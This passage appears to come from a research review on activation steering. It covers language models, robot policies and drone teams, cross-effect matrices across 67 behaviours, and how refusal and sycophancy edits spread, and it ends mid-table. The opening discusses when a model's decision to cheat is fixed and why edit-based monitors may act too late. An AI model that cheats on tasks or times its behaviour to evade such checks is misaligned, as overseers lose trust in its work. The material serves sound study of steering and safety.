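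The thesis infers that whether the model cheats is mostly determined while it processes the prompt. Yap reached a similar conclusion about autonomy because adding the vector only during the response had no detectable effect. Adding it only during the prompt had an effect of d = 0.61 on tool calls other than questions, compared with 1.01 for adding it throughout, so steering the response may still add to the effect of steering the prompt. If cheating is determined this early, an edit triggered by the first suspicious line of code could come too late. Similarly, switching a recurrent network's task signal has little effect once its ring has stored the answer.

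One vector may also help with some tasks and harm others. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, tested steering on three small language models in household, shopping, science and navigation tasks. A difference-in-means vector computed from a whole dataset lowered the average score of all three models. With Qwen3-8B, it raised success on the household tasks from 39.55% to 47.01% but cut the shopping score from 46.25 to 20.66, and the average fell from 30.63 to 22.79. The researchers then built a new vector for each task from the most similar past tasks, by contrasting successful attempts with failed ones, or useful steps with repeated and invalid ones. This raised Qwen3-8B's average to 36.32. The direction that separates good attempts from bad ones seems to depend on the task, so a vector averaged over many tasks can harm performance on some of them.

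### Steering robot arms

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Two widely studied examples are OpenVLA, which chooses each movement from a fixed set of values, and π0.5, which outputs continuous movements in batches. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove.

Some steering methods use directions that correspond to words. In these models, each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed vector, its value vector, to the activation. A 2025 method by Häon and colleagues chooses the neurons whose value vectors lie closest to a word such as "fast" and strengthens them. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this method on a real robot arm facing a pile of red chips and a pile of yellow chips. They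 always gave the instruction "Approach the chips" and steered π0.5 with six value vectors for red, six for yellow or six random vectors.

The colour vectors did not consistently move the arm towards the matching pile, and their results overlapped with those of the random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect. With ten runs per condition, the test could have missed a small effect of the colour vectors. The comparison with random vectors is still necessary, because without it a researcher could easily mistake a chance drift towards the red chips for an effect of the edit.

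Jin and colleagues also ran the robot experiment that comes closest to suppressing one task. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and looked for entries whose strength changed at recurring events, such as grasping or releasing an object. They suppressed each chosen entry during the task it came from and during a different task. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. In π0.5, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. The entries apparently contribute to movements that many tasks need, such as reaching and grasping, so suppressing one resembles damaging the shared ring in the recurrent networks.

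Adjusting how a robot performs a task worked better. Multiplying one entry in π0.5 by 1.5 made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and the arm still completed all 30 trials. Jin and colleagues found this entry in a random sample, not through their ranking of entries by events, so they have no reliable way to choose an entry for a desired change.

### The same vector at different strengths

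The best strength for an edit also varies between sets of tasks. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, studied how reinforcement learning improves π0.5. This model starts from random numbers and refines them into movements over several steps. At each refinement step, it adds vectors to its activations that depend only on the step, not on the images or the instruction. The researchers subtracted these vectors in the original model from those in the retrained one, and used the differences to steer the original model. The table gives success rates in per cent:

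| Benchmark | No edit | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1.0 | Strength 1.5 | Strength 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 82.8 | 88.2 | 84.4 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LIBERO-Object | 95.4 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 85.0 | 86.4 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| ManiSkill | 42.2 | 48.4 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 63.8 |
| MetaWorld | 42.8 | 56.4 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 57.2 |

On LIBERO-Goal, a weak edit raised the success rate from 82.8% to 88.2%, but quadrupling its strength reduced the rate to 73.2%. A linear formula fitted at low strength would have predicted further gains. The stronger edit was the best one tested on LIBERO-Object and ManiSkill, so an evaluator who tuned the strength on ManiSkill and then used it on LIBERO-Goal would have made the robot perform worse than with no edit.

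### How errors accumulate

A robot's movement changes what its camera records next, and therefore its next movement, whereas a chatbot finishes answering a single question before anything in the world responds. Suppose an edit lowers the robot's chance of completing each step safely from 99.9% to 99.5%. The difference is negligible over one step, but over 200 steps the chance of completing all of them safely falls from 82% to 37%.

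Errors in position can also add up. Let xₜ be the arm's distance from its intended path, b the extra error that an edit adds at each step, and k the fraction of the existing error that the robot corrects. Then

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)xₜ + b.

If the edit adds an error of b = 0.5 mm at each step and the robot makes no corrections, the arm is 25 mm off course after 50 steps. If the robot corrects a fraction k = 0.1 of the error at each step, the error levels off at b/k, or 5 mm. Correction limits the error here but does not remove it, because the edit keeps adding to it.

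Many robots correct themselves less often than this. In their real-robot tests, Jin and colleagues had π0.5 plan 50 movements at a time, so it used new camera images only about every 1.7 seconds. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) suggests that some of these models are sensitive to steering because they correct themselves infrequently and because handling objects can require sub-millimetre precision. They are also sensitive because they learned by copying demonstrations, which rarely include the mistakes that an edit causes and so give few examples of how to recover from them. π0.5 was most sensitive while the arm was carrying an object.

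Even a tiny change to a robot model's activations can make it fail. Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, which preserved 99.9% of their variance. The success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA selects each part of a movement from 256 values, so a small error can shift its output to a neighbouring value. The robot typically barely moved, so its next image was nearly the same as the last, and the model again produced almost no movement. π0.5, which produces continuous movements, still succeeded at least 95% of the time after the same kind of replacement.

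To see how duration matters, they set one entry in π0.5 to zero for different parts of a run, starting from positions where the unedited robot had succeeded:

| Period of suppression | Success |
|---|---|
| Last 10 steps before the expected finish | 83.9% |
| Last 30 steps | 71.1% |
| 30 earlier steps | 58.3% |
| Whole run | 16.7% |

Suppressing a random entry for the last 30 steps left success at 91.7%. Longer edits did more damage, as expected if errors accumulate. Editing the earlier 30 steps may have done more damage than editing the last 30 because errors had longer to grow. But the entry was also most active in the earlier period the researchers chose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

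### Adjusting the strength with feedback

If an edit's effect depends on the situation, a controller could measure the effect and adjust the edit. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with OpenVLA. They chose ten neurons related to motion, and tried both fixing their activity at a constant level and letting a controller set the level at each step. To make the arm move higher, they set a target c\* of twice its initial height, measured the current height cₜ, and computed the error eₜ = c\* − cₜ. The controller then set the level to

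αₜ = K_P eₜ + K_I Σ e + K_D (eₜ − eₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all errors so far and the three K values are constants that the researchers chose. The first term pushes harder when the arm is further from the target. The second builds up if the error persists, so it can overcome a steady pull from the model's original training. The third weakens the push when the error is shrinking quickly, which helps to prevent overshooting. Engineers call this a PID controller, and use it widely in ordinary machinery.

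Strong constant steering cut task success to as little as 1.8%. In one example, the arm had to put a mug in a microwave, and constant steering raised the arm so high that it hit the top of the microwave. The PID controller kept success close to the unsteered model's 71.37%. A second controller, trained by reinforcement learning, reached 73.88% when steering height and 76.12% when steering speed. It was rewarded in training for completing the task as well as for reaching the steering target, so its advantage doesn't come from feedback alone.

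Feedback is especially useful for speed. OpenVLA predicts each movement from only the current observation, and a single image doesn't show how fast the arm is moving. So a direction that correlates with speed may not control it, but a controller that measures speed over several steps can still adjust the edit.

A controller can correct only the errors it measures. If it measures height alone, it will keep raising the arm even if the gripper has dropped the mug. It also can't undo a collision, and changing the steering strength won't help much if the steering vector points the wrong way.

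The right steering direction can change as the robot moves. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a fixed direction with one recomputed from the robot's current state. In a variant of OpenVLA, the recomputed direction raised the gripper 9.8 mm relative to steering the opposite way. The fixed direction lowered it 4.2 mm, and random directions had almost no effect.

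The researchers then recomputed the direction each time the robot planned new movements. Without steering, the gripper was 11.8 cm from a white mug after 2.4 seconds. Steering it away increased that distance to 20 cm, and steering it closer reduced it to 9 cm. Steering toward or away from a second mug changed the gripper's distance to that mug by about 3 cm each way, but the robot still headed for the white one, as its task required.

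### Deciding when to steer

Another way to limit side effects is to steer only when needed. Oh and colleagues steered only when an activation's projection departed from its average in successful runs, and moved it just far enough to restore that average. Across the five benchmarks, this raised the success rates of models already trained with reinforcement learning by 2 to 4 percentage points. Steering by the same amount in random directions gave little or no improvement.

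*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the history of one autoencoder entry to choose when and how strongly to steer. The method records whether each group of three values rises, falls or changes direction. It compares the mix of these patterns so far with the mixes from 24 earlier runs, each labelled as a success or a failure. It steers only if there is enough history to compare and the current run looks more like a failure. It then predicts how different steering strengths would change the mix and chooses the strength that would make it most like the successful runs.

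With π0.5, this raised the average success rate from 69.0% to 77.7% on nine simulated tasks for two-armed robots, and from 31.1% to 52.2% on three tasks with real robots. On eight tasks from another benchmark, the unsteered model succeeded 23.63% of the time. Steering without the two conditions reduced that to 22.38%, while steering with both raised it to 36.13%.

Timing may matter more than strength. On the two-armed tasks, keeping the conditions for when to intervene but fixing the strength still gave about 75.8% success, not far below the full method. A cap has the same advantage over plain addition, since it acts only when the value passes a limit. But Zhou and colleagues were trying to make robots succeed. To suppress a goal in the same way, a researcher would need early signs that the agent was about to pursue it, and examples of runs in which it did.

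### A team of flying robots

Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, trained a second network to choose the edits. The original network flies eight small drones to their destinations around obstacles, and its weights stay fixed. At each step, the second network receives information about the drone's situation and changes a few autoencoder entries. If an entry has strength ℓ, the edited strength is

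ℓ′ = mℓ + c,

where m and c can be different for each entry and at each step. Setting m = 1 and c = 0 leaves the entry as it was.

The researchers used these edits to make the drones follow set speeds, fly in square formations or avoid surveillance cameras. They tested each behaviour in 1,000 simulated environments. The results for formations show why a test has to include protected behaviours:

| Method | Formation error | Runs without a collision |
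|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.280 | 99.5% |
| Fixed steering along one direction | 0.466 | 22.3% |
| Retraining the original network | 0.199 | 93.5% |
| Adjustable c only | 0.096 | 76.4% |
| Adjustable m and c | 0.086 | 98.5% |

The last two methods have nearly equal formation error. But adjusting only c caused collisions in almost a quarter of runs, while adjusting both m and c kept collisions almost as rare as without an edit and let 99.4% of the drones reach their destinations safely. Das and colleagues also ran the edits on four real drones, with all the computation done on board.

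This is one of the clearest cases of selective control in a moving agent, although much of the selectivity comes from the second network. That network learned which edits to make through trial and error, with a penalty for crashes and, in the formation task, a reward for approaching the destination. Its training therefore included the protected behaviours, and the researchers offer no formal guarantee that these will survive in new conditions. In the camera task, the edits couldn't avoid a conflict between goals where cameras covered most of the space, and some drones stayed out of view by stopping short of their destinations.

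## Measuring the side effects of steering across 67 behaviours

Most of the tests so far measured a few behaviours that the researchers had chosen in advance, so they would have missed any side effect outside that list. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered language models towards one behaviour at a time and scored every response for 67 behaviours, from using analogies and asking clarifying questions to writing unit tests and refusing borderline requests. They used the scores to build a cross-effect matrix for each of three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The entry in row i and column j is the effect of steering behaviour i (the source) on behaviour j (the target). Most of the 67 behaviours are habits of answering rather than goals, but each row comes close to the test that selective control requires, because it records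 how steering one behaviour affects the 66 others that should stay unchanged.

### Prompts, strengths and scores

Each steering vector is a difference in means, built from about 50 pairs of prompts that bring out or suppress the behaviour. For each model, Ong and colleagues added every vector at the same layer, near the middle of the network. A behaviour qualified as a source only if steering it shifted its own score in the intended direction. Fifty-two behaviours qualified in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The rest served only as targets.

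A side effect can show up only on prompts where the affected behaviour could occur. For example, a request for a poem won't reveal whether a model has stopped writing unit tests. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding problems, questions about a supplied document, messages from upset users, creative writing, and requests on the border of harmful.

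Ong and colleagues also had to choose which steering strengths to test. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found that as they raised the strength, the target behaviour typically became stronger and then weaker, while coherence fell throughout. A line fitted across that whole range would mix the effect of steering with the loss of coherence. Ong and colleagues looked for the widest range of strengths, negative and positive, at which every sampled response was free of heavy repetition and its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by at most 20%. They then generated four responses per prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range, or about 128,000 responses per model.

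Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, judged each response against a written rubric for each behaviour, usually on a scale from 1 to 4. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 2 and 0.4 to a rating of 3, the score is 2.4.

For each prompt p, the researchers then fitted a straight line to the scores s of target j at the different strengths α of source i. Its slope is

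β = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²,

where ᾱ is the average strength and the sums run over the 20 responses. The matrix entry Mᵢⱼ is the average slope over the 96 prompts. Multiplying it by the width of the source's range gives the change in score across that range. Suppose the strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02 and the score rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4. The slope is then 10, the width is 0.04 and the change is 0.4 points. Since this covers everything from the strongest subtraction to the strongest addition, steering an unedited model in one direction would produce only about half of it.

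Fitting a straight line also means assuming that subtracting a vector reverses the effect of adding it, which was false for the maze agent's cheese vector. The assumption causes less error here. A test for curvature rejected the straight line in 12 to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but allowing a curve improved the fit only slightly.

### Checking the measurements

Ong and colleagues counted an entry as a side effect if its average slope was large compared with the variation between prompts, after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%. The smallest change they could reliably detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, but this small check used a single random seed.

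When the researchers rebuilt each matrix from each half of the prompts, the two versions had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). At least 99 of the 100 largest effects in each half had the same sign in the other. Effects specific to one kind of prompt were much less reproducible. The matrix can therefore show that steering behaviour A raises behaviour B on average, but it can't reliably show that this happens with coding problems and not with upset users.

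A second judge from a different family, Qwen-3.6-27B, rescored some of the responses and agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93). Agreement with human ratings was worse. One of the researchers rated responses for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. The rank correlation with the judge reached the preset standard of 0.70 for only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, analogies, and simplicity for novices. These correlations are rough, as each is based on 20 responses. But initiative and giving examples, the targets in six of the nine largest effects listed for Gemma-3-4B, were not among the four. The two judges could agree closely and still misjudge such behaviours in the same way.

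### One pattern behind most of the effects

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source–target pairs with a significant effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average number of side effects per source | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant effect (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Some of the largest side effects would be hard to guess. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policies raised initiative (volunteering suggestions that the user didn't ask for) by 1.09 points across the range, and steering towards writing secure code raised it by 0.92. A developer who wanted a more security-minded coding assistant would have little reason to test for changes in initiative.

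Many of these effects follow a single pattern. Each source has a number aᵢ for how much its vector makes the model elaborate, and each target has a number bⱼ for how much its score rises when the model elaborates. The product aᵢbⱼ predicts the value of each cell in the matrix. These products account for about 64% of the variance in all three models. Initiative, giving examples and building up an explanation in steps have positive values of b, while punchy copy and minimal answers have negative ones. This resembles Yap's finding that vectors with different labels moved a tool-using model from asking towards acting.

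The elaboration pattern remained just as dominant after Ong and colleagues removed the part of each score that response length predicted, so it does not arise simply because the judge gives longer answers higher marks. Overlap between the rubrics does not explain it either, because in unsteered text the strongest pattern among the 67 scores accounted for only 9 to 10% of the variance. However, in 43 to 50% of the significant effects, the elaboration pattern accounted for less than half of the effect.

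### When steering A raises B and steering B lowers A

In the two-dimensional worked example, suppressing A changed B by as much as suppressing B would have changed A. The effects were equal because each edit moved the activation along the gradient of the behaviour it suppressed, and g_Aᵀg_B equals g_Bᵀg_A. A difference-in-means vector vᵢ need not point along the gradient gᵢ. Adding vᵢ changes behaviour j by about gⱼᵀvᵢ, while adding vⱼ changes behaviour i by about gᵢᵀvⱼ. These two products have no vectors in common, so they can differ in size and even in sign.

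They often do. Among pairs with a significant effect in both directions, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer covers more points and so includes more caveats, while the vector for uncertainty leads to short, guarded answers. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but a small example shows how it could work. Let the first coordinate stand for detail and the second for hedging, with

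- v_T = (1, 0) and g_T = (1, 0) for thoroughness
- v_U = (−0.6, 0.8) and g_U = (0.3, 0.9) for uncertainty disclosure.

| Edit | Change in thoroughness | Change in uncertainty disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Add v_T | +1 | +0.3 |
| Add v_U | −0.6 | +0.54 |

Adding either vector strengthens its own behaviour, but adding v_T also raises uncertainty disclosure, whereas adding v_U lowers thoroughness. The cosine similarity between the vectors is −0.6, which wrongly suggests that both side effects are negative. Any symmetric measure of similarity, where f(v_T, v_U) = f(v_U, v_T), must get at least one of these effects wrong because it gives the same prediction for both.

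These reversals don't appear to be noise. Ong and colleagues found 39 such pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen. They then checked whether both effects in a pair passed a further test in their observed directions. All 39 pairs passed in Gemma-3-4B, as did 89 of the 90 they could test in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of the 53 in Qwen.

### How much cosine similarity predicts

To test how well cosine similarity predicts side effects, the researchers fitted a line from the cosines to the matrix entries, leaving out one behaviour's row and column at a time and predicting the missing entries. The cosines explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best variant of cosine similarity for each model explained 22%, 23% and 19%, respectively. In the Gemma models this was whitening, which gives less weight to axes along which activations vary a lot, and in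 Qwen it was the ordinary cosine. Knowing which variant to use for a model requires the measured matrix.

Reversed signs can't fully explain this failure, since about three quarters or more of the pairs with effects in both directions had matching signs. The cosine between two steering vectors also doesn't measure how later layers respond to either one.

A common safety check is to measure the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction. In these three models, that cosine did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal, so a low value was not evidence that the edit would leave refusal unchanged. Cosines were more informative in two other studies. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variance in one safety measure in five of six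 models. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports that the overlap between emotion directions in a speech model accounted for steering that missed its target. Cosines may predict side effects for a few well-defined directions but not across a long, varied list of behaviours.

### Forecasting an effect before steering

Ong and colleagues tried to predict the matrix without steering the model at all. Their method has four steps:

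1. Collect ordinary, unsteered responses (1,288 for each Gemma model and 2,039 for Qwen). Record the activations at the layer where steering would take place and at a layer four or five further on, and have the judge score all 67 behaviours.
2. For each behaviour j, train a linear probe rⱼ that predicts its score from the later activation.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. This is the propagation map, an estimate of how a change at the first layer travels to the second.
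4. Pass the steering vector through the map and read the result with the probe. The forecast is rⱼᵀWvᵢ.

The forecast effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B can differ from that of steering B on A, because the source enters as a steering vector and the target as a probe. In the small example, the method would give the correct values, +0.3 and −0.6, if W left vectors unchanged and the probes matched the gradients. It can also forecast effects on behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, since a target needs only a probe.

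The researchers tested the forecasts on sources whose measured effects they had held out. They used only targets that the probes could recognise reliably, between 37 and 46 depending on the model. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects:

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
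| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar measured source | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The map helps, but anyone who already has a measured matrix can do better by copying from a similar behaviour. On all 67 targets, the forecast's correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30, and the forecast no longer beat every simpler method in the Gemma models.

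For the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity was right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time on its own strongest tenth of predictions. On matched pairs, the difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from zero. The forecast has clearer advantages in ranking effects and in covering targets without a working steering vector.

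The forecast is poor at finding the largest side effects. Its strongest tenth of predictions included only 18 to 23% of the largest tenth of measured effects, although it got the direction of those right at least 90% of the time. The size of an effect depends mostly on the target, because some behaviours move easily whatever the source. If an auditor tested the five targets with the largest forecasts, 25 to 34% of them would be among the most affected. Choosing the five that had moved most on average under other vectors would raise that to 42 to 54%. An auditor who has those averages could use them to decide which behaviours to test, and use the forecast to guess which way each will move.

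W is fitted to how activations vary together in ordinary text, so it could mistake correlation for influence. But when the researchers steered the model and applied the probes to the actual change in activations, the correlation between predicted and measured effects improved clearly only in Gemma-3-12B. Most of the remaining error came from the probes. When the researchers refitted them to the measured effects of other sources, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. As with the birth-year probe, being able to read a property from ordinary activations was not enough to predict the effects of steering.

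*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) attempts a similar forecast for individual entries in sparse autoencoders. For 300 entries in each of four models, Duan recorded properties such as how crowded an entry's direction is and how often it is active along with others. Duan then used a regression on these properties to choose entries predicted to have consistent effects and disturb few others. On new text, the chosen entries did better on both measures in GPT-2-small, but only on consistency in Pythia-70M and only on disturbance in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-2B the benefit was partial. The most useful properties also differed between models, so a regression fitted to one model may need refitting for another.

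### The list of behaviours, the scoring and the models

The share of coupled pairs depends on which behaviours are on the list. Many of the 67 concern how much a model volunteers or explains, which favours an elaboration pattern. Ong and colleagues found that pairs of behaviours that rarely occur together in ordinary text were no more common among the significant effects than among all pairs, but near-synonyms could still inflate the count. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a different list in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5-mini, to adopt one of 13 styles, such as "friendly" or "professional". On average, 56% of the pairs showed a significant shift of at least ten percentage points in how often a judge preferred the styled response. This suggests that side effects are common beyond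 small models, but the study used written instructions rather than changes to activations.

The scoring method also affects the side effects measured. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety, several of them multiple-choice tests that need no judge, and still found substantial side effects in three models. Their summary measure squares each change before averaging, so it captures the size of the changes in other behaviours but not their direction. A behaviour already near the top of its scale also has little room to rise. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found that steering barely increased traits such as resourcefulness, which both of their models already showed strongly. A small entry in a cross-effect matrix may therefore reflect a ceiling on the score rather than independence inside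 the network.

The matrix also covers only one vector at a time. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 traits. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points (out of 100) lower than when steered alone. In all of these pairs, the model didn't strongly show either trait by default.

The relationship between model size and side effects is unclear. The larger Gemma model had more side effects than the smaller one, but the researchers could also steer it more strongly before it became incoherent. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods in two Gemma-2 models and found that the effect on the target and the side effects generally grow together as strength increases, so the wider range of strengths might alone explain some of the difference. The kind of side effect can also differ between models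 of similar size. Effects on the core safety behaviours mostly lay outside the elaboration pattern in the two Gemma models, but that pattern accounted for more than half of them in Qwen. A developer who found that making Gemma more talkative did not affect its refusals could not assume the same of Qwen, let alone of a much larger model.

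## Refusal, sycophancy and social bias: why one edit spreads further than another

In the 67-behaviour matrix, some steering vectors changed many more behaviours than others, and the cosine between two vectors explained little of the difference. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) try to explain such differences by how much the subspaces for two behaviours overlap and how close each subspace lies to the model's final decision. They study refusal and sycophancy in six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

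They compare narrower behaviours than those names suggest. For refusal, they compare five kinds of request: harmful, infringing copyright, sexual, deceptive or malicious, and against a platform's policy. For sycophancy, they compare a model's agreement with users about geography, history, maths, science and matters of opinion. Their results show how an edit aimed at one kind of refusal spreads to other kinds of refusal, and likewise for sycophancy. They never edit refusal and measure the effect on sycophancy, or the reverse.

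### Behaviours as planes

Sharma and colleagues gave each model the same request under two instructions, one to be as helpful as possible and one to follow safety policies strictly. They subtracted one activation from the other to get a contrast vector for each request. They then subtracted the average of these vectors, which a difference-in-means method would have used, and kept the two directions along which the contrasts varied most. These two directions define a plane.

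Two planes in a space of many dimensions have two principal angles. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other. The second, θ₂, is the angle between the directions that remain in each plane, at right angles to the first pair. The overlap is the mean squared cosine:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂) / 2.

The overlap is 1 for identical planes and 0 for completely orthogonal ones. For example, suppose one plane is spanned by (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the other by (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The closest pair of directions has a cosine of 0.8 and the remaining pair is orthogonal, so the overlap is (0.64 + 0)/2 = 0.32. Two random planes in 4,096 dimensions have an overlap of about 0.0005.

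### The decision margin

To measure refusal, the researchers asked the model to begin its answer with REFUSE or COMPLY and computed the decision margin,

μ = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY).

Probabilities of 0.9 for refusing and 0.1 for not refusing give a margin of about 2.2. Lowering the margin by 4 divides the odds of refusing by about 55. The margin is more sensitive than a count of refusals, but it measures the choice between two labels, not what the model would go on to write.

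The planes might overlap only because every kind of refusal involves this same choice. Sharma and colleagues therefore pooled the contrasts from all five kinds, found the main axes of variation, and chose the two that correlated most strongly with the margin. They removed these two decision directions from the contrasts before measuring overlap.

In the last 12 layers of Llama-3-8B, this lowered the average overlap from 0.83 to 0.67, as one would expect if the shared decision had inflated it. But the average rose slightly in Gemma-2-9B, from 0.25 to 0.27, and in Mistral-7B, from 0.30 to 0.33. The shared decision therefore doesn't account for most of the overlap in any of the three models.

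### Why overlap predicts so little

The researchers then removed one kind's plane from the model's activations and measured how much the margin changed for every kind. These planes still included the decision directions. On average, an edit changed the margin for its own kind by 3.1 to 5.0, depending on the model, and the margins for the others by 3.0 to 4.7. Removing random planes changed the margins by less than 0.03, so the side effects depend on which two dimensions are removed.

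Removing more dimensions made the edits less selective. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, removing a single direction changed the target by 2.1 and the other kinds by 1.2. With two directions the changes were 4.3 and 3.8, and with three they were 4.2 and 5.1.

Pairs of planes with more overlap tended to have larger side effects, but the correlations were only 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.21 in Mistral-7B. Overlap accounts for about 18%, 3% and 5% of the variance, respectively. The larger models Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B had correlations of 0.35 and 0.21, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern. The correlation also depends on how many decision directions the researchers remove first. In Llama-3-8B, it fell from 0.54 with one direction removed to 0.02 with four.

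Like cosine similarity, overlap is symmetric, so it can't explain asymmetric effects. In Gemma-2-9B, the planes for deceptive and sexual requests overlapped more than those for any other pair of request types, at 0.69. Removing the plane for deceptive requests lowered the margin for sexual requests by 7.55, but removing the plane for sexual requests raised the margin for deceptive ones by 1.03. In the same model, the planes for sycophancy about maths and science had an overlap of 0.84. Removing the maths plane reduced sycophancy about science by 3.15, while removing the science plane increased sycophancy about maths by 0.25.

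### Closeness to the final decision

Sharma and colleagues propose that an edit spreads further when its plane lies closer to the decision directions, a property they call decision coupling. A small example shows how this could produce asymmetric effects. Suppose the margin for every kind of request equals the first coordinate of the activation, and the activation is (5, 0). Behaviour A has the direction (1, 0) and behaviour B has (0.6, 0.8). Ablating A's direction lowers the margin by 5, while ablating B's lowers it by 1.8. Editing A therefore affects B more than editing B affects A, even though the overlap between their directions is 0.36 either way.

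The angle to the decision isn't enough to predict the effect, however. If the activation is (5, −10), the angle is the same as before, but ablating B's direction raises the margin by 3 because the activation's component along that direction is now negative.

In Llama-3-8B, the results for sycophancy fit the proposal well. The maths and science planes lay within about 11 degrees of the decision directions, and removing them changed the other margins by more than 6 on average. Geography and history, at 17 degrees, changed them by about 3.3, and opinion, at 32 degrees, by 1.5. The results for refusal in the other two models of similar size do not fit. The table gives the smaller principal angle between each plane and the decision directions, and the average change in the margins for the other four kinds when the researchers removed that plane:

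| Plane removed | Angle, Gemma-2-9B | Change, Gemma-2-9B | Angle, Mistral-7B | Change, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 37.2° | +3.2 | 71.6° | −1.5 |
| Against policy | 49.0° | −7.8 | 64.5° | −15.2 |
| Harmful | 57.2° | −0.3 | 72.8° | −0.2 |
| Deceptive or malicious | 75.2° | −7.4 | 34.9° | −0.5 |
| Sexual content | 79.7° | +0.8 | 56.4° | −16.8 |

In Mistral-7B, the plane closest to the decision had one of the smallest effects, while in Gemma-2-9B, the plane for deceptive requests had one of the largest despite being nearly orthogonal to the decision. For the three bigger models, larger angles are associated with stronger side effects in one of the researchers' analyses, but in another the strongest effects occur where the angle is small and the overlap is high.

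The ablations are experiments, so they show that removing a plane causes the margins to change. The evidence for the roles of overlap and decision coupling is correlational, because no experiment changed a plane's angle or overlap while holding everything else fixed.

The source of the edit clearly matters. Removing the policy plane in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margins for all five kinds of refusal by similar amounts, between 6.7 and 8.7, whereas in the 67-behaviour matrix the size of an effect depended mostly on the target. The difference is probably because the five targets here are the same choice between two words, made on different prompts. Anything that shifts that choice will appear as a side effect on every other kind of refusal, even if the model represents the requests separately.

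### Side effects across areas of safety

A test of how far edits spread should therefore include behaviours that don't all depend on one choice. Siu and colleagues provide such a test in their SteeringSafety benchmark. They steered three models to reduce refusal, hallucination or bias, using five methods, and measured the effects on everything else. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

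√(average of (score after steering − score before)²).

If three scores stay the same and a fourth falls by 20 percentage points, the entanglement is 10 points. The table gives the results in percentage points, combined across methods and models:

| Area measured | Steering refusal | Steering hallucination | Steering bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours, such as sycophancy | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
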